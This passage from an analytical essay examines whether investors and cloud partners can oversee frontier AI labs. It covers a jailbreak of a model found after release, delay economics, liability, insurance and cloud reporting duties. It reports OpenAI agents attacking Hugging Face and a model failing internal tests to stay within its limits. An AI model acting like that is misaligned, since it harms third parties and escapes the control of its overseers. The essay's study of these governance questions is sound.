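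The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos beyond the list they had approved. Amazon's warning probably determined when the government acted, but the government might have acted without it.

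People still disagree about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that it exposed only minor security flaws and that other public models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line". She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending computer systems need AI to answer. Anthropic had given her the findings, though, presumably expecting her to be sympathetic.

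The government's side blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident". A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

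Anthropic added safeguards against the jailbreak before the model returned. This is some evidence that the flaw was worth fixing, but Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it could sell the model again, so it might have added the safeguards even if it thought they were unnecessary.

Amazon met the first two tests of oversight better than any other backer is known to have. Its researchers learned about a model's safety through their own work instead of relying on the lab's assurances, and they had the skill to judge what they found. But they did so only after launch, when Amazon was already selling the model. Amazon had no published right to test Fable 5 before release, and its researchers could have made the same discovery if they had been ordinary customers.

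The government imposed the penalty. Amazon had billions of dollars and a great deal of computing at stake in its relationship with Anthropic, and it could have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock, but none of the published accounts describes it using this power against the lab. InfoQ reported that Amazon removed the models from Bedrock on 12 June because Anthropic asked it to.

Most of Amazon's commercial interests gave it reason to keep quiet. It owned a large part of Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, and it earned money each time a Bedrock customer used the model. But it also sells cloud services to the government and to companies that a cyberattack could harm, and an attack using a model it hosted would have embarrassed it. Amazon also had an interest in rival models, its own and OpenAI's. An executive could have weighed all of this and still been sincerely worried about the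 flaw.

The warning had serious downsides. Customers around the world lost a model they had paid for, including people who used it to defend computer systems, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could not use it. One person told Axios that the episode had created a de facto licensing system in which no lab would dare to defy the White House. Amazon may hesitate to give another warning. One of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Labs may also become more careful about what they show a backer that reports to the government.

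In response to the episode, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Fortune (2026). It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Such a system would give cloud partners a regular role in judging safety failures, which none of their known contracts had given them. It might also help their business, because a jailbreak with a low score would be less likely to get a popular model withdrawn.

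### Backers and the incidents at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the strongest public demands came from Hugging Face itself. Its CEO, Clem Delangue, travelled to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. He asked for complete records of the attack so that independent researchers could study it, and challenged OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

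Delangue had no vote, contract or money he could use to force OpenAI to agree. Microsoft may have asked for the same records, and its request would have been much harder to refuse because it owned about a quarter of OpenAI and rented it much of its computing power.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Reuters reported that it then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits. OpenAI presented the pauses as its own decisions. Its backers had reasons to oppose such delays, since they sell its models and some were waiting for it to list its shares. They also had reason to accept them, since another attack shortly before a listing could have cost them far more.

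Public silence from a backer is fairly good evidence that it did nothing drastic. If Microsoft had cut off a large part of OpenAI's computing, customers would have noticed and its payments from OpenAI would have fallen. But those payments rose in the quarter to September, which included the attack and the first pauses. Silence is very weak evidence about private persuasion, because Satya Nadella could have called Altman to ask him to hold back a model or to move faster, and neither request would appear in Microsoft's accounts.

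Nadella did speak publicly on 10 October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed further incidents. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella's AI safety plan* (2026) reported that, in a long post, he told companies that use AI to assume "a model is compromised and contain it from the start". He wrote that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and that companies should keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. He also called for independent audits and disclosure of serious failures. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reported that he said companies should not simply rely on model makers' assurances.

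Most of this advice is sensible, and it is striking that it comes from the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside shareholder. But Microsoft also sells security software and rents out models from several labs, so customers who followed his advice to use more than one model and keep their controls separate would have good reason to buy more from it.

Nadella's proposals mostly concern how customers can protect themselves from a model once they have it. Microsoft could go further by refusing to sell OpenAI's models until an independent auditor has examined them. His advice to customers suggests he understands why someone might want this, but the reported proposals do not include it.

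Microsoft also put limits on its own work. On 14 September, its AI researchers published principles under which the company would not build models designed to escape human control or deceive users.

Two weeks later several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Nadella was absent, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit. Google and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Google and Nvidia therefore made promises about their own conduct, not about checking the labs they finance.

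### Venture funds

Venture funds have less technical knowledge than cloud companies, so their oversight depends heavily on what they ask before they invest. In 2023 Amnesty International's US branch and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks how companies behave, surveyed two accelerators that give start-ups money and training, and the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI. Only one of the twelve said it looked into human rights before investing. Three publicly committed to considering responsible technology, and one of the twelve explicitly committed to human rights.

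The sample of twelve was small, but it covered the largest funds in the field. The survey's main weakness is that it measured what firms said about their policies, not what they did. Partners might question founders closely about misuse without a written policy, or never read the excellent policy their fund has. Human rights are also only part of the subject, since a fund could check carefully whether a product discriminates against some users without asking whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Still, funds that did not claim to check for human rights risks seem unlikely to have checked for newer ones such as help with making weapons.

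In November 2023, more than 30 venture firms backed voluntary commitments written by Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit. The firms said they would encourage the start-ups they finance to assess the risks of their AI products, test them and be open about how they work. The commitments include no penalty for firms that ignore them. They are also aimed at small start-ups, which need the money and may listen to their investors. A fund that owns less than 1% of OpenAI or Anthropic has much less influence, because the lab can easily replace it with another investor.

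### Investors who put safety first

Some investors have backed a lab partly because they feared what AI might do. The best known is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and later co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. He was an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

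Leading Anthropic's first round gave Tallinn some influence over how the company began. The founders already wanted a structure that would let it put safety ahead of profit, and Tallinn agreed with them, so he was unlikely to object. Accepting that structure may have been his most useful contribution, though it is hard to tell whether the founders would have done the same without him.

His influence afterwards was much smaller. In March 2023 he and thousands of others signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic did not announce a pause, and although he was one of its most important early investors, he could not use his shares to force one. Before the listing, investors like him could together elect only one director, and large later rounds will have diluted any early stake.

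Tallinn could still use his shares to promote safety by selling them and spending the money on research or on campaigns for regulation. This would probably do more than voting the shares, but he would be acting from outside the lab rather than overseeing it.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also said that he wanted to protect humanity from dangerous technology. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, which had no obligation to pursue his aims.

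## Why would a commercial backer protect the public, and could better terms make it do so?

Jaan Tallinn backed Anthropic partly because he feared what AI might do, but most backers are companies and funds that want a return. They may still want a lab to be careful, because an accident would destroy part of their investment. But much of the damage would fall on other people, and backers have less reason to pay to prevent that.

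### What a delay is worth, and to whom

A hypothetical lab could postpone a new model to do more safety work. The delay would cost the lab $20 billion of its value, but it would also lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would destroy $1,000 billion of the lab's value and do $5,000 billion of harm to others.

On average, the delay saves 1% of the value the accident would destroy. The lab's shareholders save $10 billion, half of what the delay costs them, so they would rather release the model without delay. Society as a whole, including the shareholders, saves $60 billion, three times the cost.

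A larger stake may give a backer more power over the lab, but it gives the backer no more reason to want the delay. The delay costs an investor with 10% of the lab $2 billion and saves it $1 billion. It costs an investor with 50% $10 billion and saves it $5 billion.

Shareholders do want some safety. They would accept the same $20 billion delay if it cut the risk by more than two points, but society would benefit from the delay if it cut the risk by more than a third of a point. An investor can therefore care about safety, insist on it when the danger is obvious, and still reject many precautions that would benefit the public.

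The actual gap may be wider. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that precautions cost money now, while the harm they prevent is uncertain and may come much later. The delay matters most for a venture fund that plans to sell its stake. If half the risk falls after the sale and buyers do not allow for it in the price, the fund counts a saving of $5 billion instead of $10 billion. The report also notes that fear for its reputation gives a company a reason to take precautions. It acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in AI are lacking, so these arguments rest on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

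The profit motive encourages some kinds of safety more than others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI system and bear costs when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for a safer system, so the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fees. But the economic model leaves out catastrophic risks, whose victims may not be customers. A backer's commercial interest probably protects a bank that uses a lab's chatbot better than it protects strangers whom criminals attack with the lab's AI.

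### What a backer stands to lose elsewhere

Cloud partners have more at stake than their shares. Delaying a model's release costs them fees from selling the model and some of the rent for running it, which gives them an extra reason to oppose a delay. But an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of trust that damage the rest of their business.

Microsoft owns about 24% of OpenAI, and Amazon would own about 24% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes. In the hypothetical case, the delay costs a backer with a 24% stake $4.8 billion and saves it $2.4 billion on its shares. To break even, the backer would need the accident to threaten its other businesses with a loss of $240 billion, which is nearly 9% of Amazon's value of about $2.8 trillion in early December 2026. If the delay also cost the backer $1 billion in cloud profits, the threatened loss would have to be $340 billion,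 or about 12% of Amazon's value.

Such a loss is plausible after an accident that did $5 trillion of harm, especially for a company that sold the model under its own name. A big cloud company may therefore have better reasons for caution than a lab's other owners, which fits with Amazon's decision to warn officials about Fable 5. But the cloud company would lose this extra reason for caution if people blamed only the lab.

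If a backer has other business to protect, a smaller stake in the lab makes it more likely to favor the delay. An investor with 5% would want the delay if the accident threatened more than $50 billion of its other business. But a company with a small stake and a large reputation may have little power over the lab.

### Stakes in rival labs

A backer can also own part of a competitor. Suppose that when the lab delays its model, customers switch to a rival, which gains 60% of what the lab loses. The cost of the delay to both companies' shareholders combined is then $8 billion instead of $20 billion. That is less than the $10 billion the delay saves, so a backer with equal stakes in both companies now favours it.

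The table gives the results in billions of dollars, leaving out cloud revenue and reputation.

| Who is deciding | Cost of the delay | Average saving | Favours the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, with no rival | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| All the lab's shareholders | 20 | 10 | No |
| A backer with 24% of the lab | 4.8 | 2.4 | No |
| A backer with 24% of the lab and 24% of a rival | 1.9 | 2.4 | Yes |

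This result depends on the assumption that the rival gains customers from a delay but nothing from an accident. If the rival also picked up 60% of the value the accident destroyed, the saving would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion, and a backer with equal stakes would again oppose the delay. A backer's incentive to be careful is strongest when an accident would frighten customers and governments away from the whole industry.

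The risk may also move to the rival. If the rival rushed to serve its new customers and raised its own chance of a similar accident by half a percentage point, the combined saving for shareholders would fall to $5 billion, less than the $8 billion cost. Society would still be safer, but by only half as much as before.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI labs. Three racing labs get through "takeoff", a period of rapid AI development, in 18 months. Under a common rule that binds all three, it takes 69 months. One lab's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, and an accord that lets each lab choose how much computing it puts into research does not slow the race at all. An investor with equal stakes in every lab would want something like the common rule. But that rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, which excludes losses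 to everyone else, so such an investor would still ignore most of the harm in the hypothetical accident.

Amazon's actual stakes in the two labs are far from equal. It had paid $15 billion for shares in OpenAI, roughly 2% of the company at its autumn value, and held about 24% of Anthropic, counting the notes. On the hypothetical figures, a delay at OpenAI would cost Amazon $0.4 billion and bring it $2.9 billion through Anthropic. A delay at Anthropic would cost it $4.8 billion and bring it about $0.2 billion through OpenAI. Amazon therefore has good reason to be strict with OpenAI.

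Competition law treats a backer's incentive to delay a rival lab as a danger. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and all of its own AI business. If Google's models picked up all the customers Anthropic lost during a delay, Google would lose $2.7 billion through its stake and gain $12 billion through its own business. It would want the delay even if it did nothing for safety. Ferguson had this kind of motive in mind when he warned that the FTC must stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken a possible competitor. Customers would pay more and wait longer for better products, and a regulator could hardly tell whether the delay was meant to improve safety or to help Google's own business.

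In October 2024, OpenAI asked its investors not to invest in five AI start-ups, including one founded by Ilya Sutskever, according to a Reuters report cited in the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). A lab has understandable reasons to want this, since an investor that also backs a rival might leak the lab's plans or care less if it fell behind. But the restriction also excludes investors who could afford to let the lab slow down.

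Other arrangements could ease the race without giving one owner power over several labs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, as an option for research, agreements between companies to share benefits and windfall profits. These would work much like equal stakes and raise similar questions for competition authorities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes narrower coordination on safety research. Labs could share test methods without agreeing on prices or release dates, which would pose less risk to customers. However, each lab would still lose money by delaying alone.

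### What scholars expect of backers

Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum take a hopeful view in *Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2021), which surveys ways to steer AI companies towards the public interest. Investors and business partners are two of the nine kinds of actor they discuss; the others include managers, workers, governments and the media. They found that these groups achieve most when several act together.

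A commercial backer considers only its own losses from an accident, but courts, journalists and customers can all increase those losses. Similarly, in the Fable 5 episode, Amazon found the flaw, but the government imposed the penalty.

*Amoral Drift* is more pessimistic. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on why companies abandon social goals, a process they call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to raise the share price and deter the bidder.

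Private labs have few small shareholders, so the Harvard chapter attributes the pressure for profit to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of the lab's future profits and whose work or computers the lab cannot do without. Salaried workers and suppliers awaiting payment normally prefer a stable company because they gain little from a spectacular success. Being paid in shares makes them more willing to take risks. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but left them exposed to superstakeholders, who have the same interest in profit and more power to harm the company.

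Amazon's contract with Anthropic shows why the form of payment matters. If Amazon held only this contract, with its minimum payments, and no shares, a short delay would cost it little revenue, while an accident that bankrupted Anthropic could cost it up to $110 billion. Reducing the probability of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth up to $1.1 billion to Amazon, so it might well want a delay that it would oppose as a shareholder.

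The chapter describes its account of the 2023 crisis as speculative, and its warnings about Anthropic are still predictions. But it identifies a weakness in Anthropic's trust that others missed. Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the company and large groups of its shareholders could sue to enforce the trust's terms. Shareholders might sue trustees for harming the business, but they would hardly sue them for letting it take profitable risks.

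Law professor Roberto Tallarita had already applied the idea of amoral drift to AI labs just after the crisis. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. If a company limited only investors, its founders would answer to few outsiders, as critics say is the case at Anthropic.

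Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite problem. They compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board pursued social causes while Unilever owned the business. In all three cases, investors supply the money but cannot make the final decision on how managers balance profit against the mission, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). Their concern is fair to investors, since in the example investors pay $20 billion to save $10 billion. But a board that investors could overrule would probably refuse the delay, and people outside the company would lose much more than the investors gained.

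### Safety conditions on funding

A backer could promise a lab money in instalments and release each one only if the lab met a safety condition. The idea is attractive because backers already pay in instalments and could add such a condition without a new law. So far, though, every published condition is commercial.

The clause would change the lab's decision in the hypothetical case only if losing the tranche cost its shareholders more than $10 billion. Their loss is the cost of raising the money elsewhere, which is usually much smaller than the tranche. If a lab could replace a $20 billion tranche by selling shares to other investors at a 5% discount, its shareholders would lose only about $1 billion. The clause would work better against a lab that was short of money, or if every large investor insisted on it.

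The backer might also waive the condition, since it would lose money on the delay too. The contract could give the decision to someone without shares in the lab, such as a state attorney general or an independent evaluator, but a backer that wanted to be able to waive the condition would have little reason to agree.

The main difficulty is wording the terms. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) examine the clause that tied Microsoft's rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and suggest that such a threshold may reward companies for postponing a declaration, describing their systems vaguely or letting the definition shift. A safety threshold that decided whether a lab got $10 billion would encourage the same behaviour. Managers might test less to avoid finding something that stopped the payment.

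*Amoral Drift* discusses loans that could reverse the incentive. With a "corporate social responsibility bond", the borrower need not repay if it meets a social goal. If investors lent the hypothetical lab $15 billion on these terms, the delay would cost shareholders $5 billion instead of $20 billion and still save them $10 billion, so they would choose it. Another proposal, "flexible low-yield paper", is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake.

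Few investors want to lend $15 billion in the hope of not being repaid. The chapter identifies this shortage of public-spirited money as the main obstacle, and a private lab cannot easily raise it from the general public. A government might reasonably make such a loan, since the delay would save people outside the lab $50 billion on average. But taxpayers would be paying a very rich company not to endanger them, and other labs would soon ask for the same terms.

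### A right to outside evaluation

A backer could instead demand that independent experts test a model before the lab releases it. Testing costs much less than a long delay, and it can change what shareholders want.

In the hypothetical case, the one-point risk could be an average. Perhaps a delay would do nothing for nine models out of ten, but would cut the chance of the accident by ten points for the tenth. Shareholders who cannot tell the models apart will refuse every delay, because each one costs $20 billion and saves them only $10 billion on average. If an evaluator identifies the dangerous model, delaying it saves shareholders $100 billion for the same cost, so they will want the delay, as the public does.

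This is the strongest of the contractual proposals because a backer could want it for its own benefit. A backer usually depends on what managers tell it, while the managers may already know what their staff have found.

Many backers with the power to demand a test of a lab's model also compete with the lab. The results could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a backer such as Google could use a doubtful result to delay its release. The evaluator could send the details to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, and tell backers only that the test was complete and whether it found a serious problem. That would protect the lab's secrets but leave backers unable to judge the findings themselves.

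Evaluators can also miss dangers. A backer that hears nothing alarming may press harder for a quick release, so a poor test could be worse than none. A right to have the model tested doesn't include a right to stop its release, either. If the evaluator found a smaller danger that would cost society $60 billion and shareholders $10 billion, the lab and its backer would still have reason to go ahead.

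### Making backers liable

The most direct way to change the arithmetic is to make someone pay for the $5,000 billion of harm. The lab could not pay for it alone. Suppose it was worth $1,500 billion before the accident, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed. After the accident it would have $500 billion left, a tenth of what it owed. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay its victims "judgment-proof". Making the lab liable would increase what shareholders save by preventing the accident by $5 billion, to $15 billion, which is still less than the $20 billion cost of prevention.

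Extending liability to backers would close the gap, even if it covered only part of the harm. If owners together had to pay a further $500 billion, the delay would be worth as much as it cost. A backer with a 24% stake would owe $120 billion, roughly 4% of Amazon's market value. A company of Amazon's size could bear that loss, though it would be heavy.

The law normally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, which encourages people to put money into risky companies. But *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special companies to answer for the actions of AI agents, notes that "*limited* liability does not mean no liability". Existing legal doctrines already expose the owners of such companies to claims in some cases. The paper also warns that liability deters nothing when the owner had no practical means of preventing the harm. A small venture fund could argue that it had no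 such means more convincingly than a cloud partner that tested and sold the model.

Liability that depends on a backer's involvement discourages oversight. If courts held backers responsible for what they knew or could control, backers would be safest holding non-voting shares, declining board papers and not asking about safety tests. Under such a rule, Amazon's researchers might never have looked for the flaw in Fable 5. Liability in proportion to ownership would avoid this problem, but it would also fall on passive investors. It might drive away pension funds but not foreign governments that courts could not easily reach.

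Assigning blame would also be hard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because victims may struggle to link a harm to a design decision. Developers, users and companies that build products on a model already share responsibility, and adding backers would bring another party into any dispute.

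*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different approach, borrowed from the nuclear industry. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for a catastrophe even if they had not been careless, but only up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and makes the risk easier to insure. But it would also free backers from any claim, when the arithmetic supports making them liable unless insurance creates the incentive to protect the public instead.

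*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a commercial backer could be made to protect the public if governments required the leading labs to insure against catastrophic risks, because insurers would then enforce minimum precautions. An insurer has more reason than a shareholder to be cautious, since it bears the losses and gets none of the gains from an early release. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on the size of the policy. An insurer with a $1,000 billion policy would save $10 billion from the delay and could pass this on as a lower premium, which would make the lab's shareholders indifferent between delaying and releasing early. With a $100 billion policy, it would save only $1 billion.

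*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) advises investors to value companies by their ability to absorb and insure extreme risks, and to fund tools that check what AI systems do. This advice is sensible if the law makes those risks expensive. Otherwise, an investor who follows it will often lose out to one who does not.

Others want to reduce liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting labs join private certification schemes under government supervision in exchange for protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Labs would gain legal certainty and might accept tests they now avoid. But shareholders would have even less reason to pay for a delay, so the public would depend on the certifiers to demand one.

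### Requiring cloud providers to report

Cloud partners could report on the labs to the government instead of overseeing them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that companies renting out large amounts of computing could take on: protecting models from theft, keeping records of who uses their computers, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Banks do something similar when they check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

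Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one, and how much computing it uses. A provider could therefore catch a lab that hid a very large training run. To find out what data the lab used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, the provider would have to look at the lab's code and data. Confidential computing, which lets a customer prove facts about its work without revealing the rest, might eventually help, but it needs more research. A lab could also split a training run between several providers, who would notice only if they shared information.

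The United States had begun to build such a system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cloud rules would not have covered American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though those labs had to report their own large training runs.

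A backer cannot quietly waive a duty to report, as it can a contractual right. But a cloud partner that owns part of a lab has a reason to stay silent. If reporting a breach led the government to impose the hypothetical delay, a partner with a 24% stake would lose $2.4 billion on balance. If regulators caught one silent provider in five, the fine would have to exceed $12 billion to make reporting worthwhile. Heim and colleagues also warn that closely linked companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and, later, licences for the cloud providers.

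A backer might also report too much. SpaceX both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, so it would gain from the lab's trouble. Regulators would need to be able to check a report before acting on it.

All these proposals rely on a few companies that are already very powerful. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google also tested the labs' models and enforced the rules, a start-up that competed with them would have to show them even more of its work. Cen and colleagues note that companies that control scarce resources can set prices and indirectly control the risks that reach everyone who depends on them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, adds in its discussion of governance failures that dependence on a few giant cloud providers could spread one company's failure to many AI systems at once.

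A narrow duty to report limits this danger better than a right to decide, because the provider would pass on facts about computing and officials answerable to the public would choose what to do. Heim and colleagues would go further and consider using competition law to limit the partnerships that give providers most reason to collude. This conflicts with the case for letting one company own stakes in several labs. A government would try to reduce cloud companies' stakes if it wanted them to report honestly, but would let them buy more if it hoped shared ownership would slow the race between labs.
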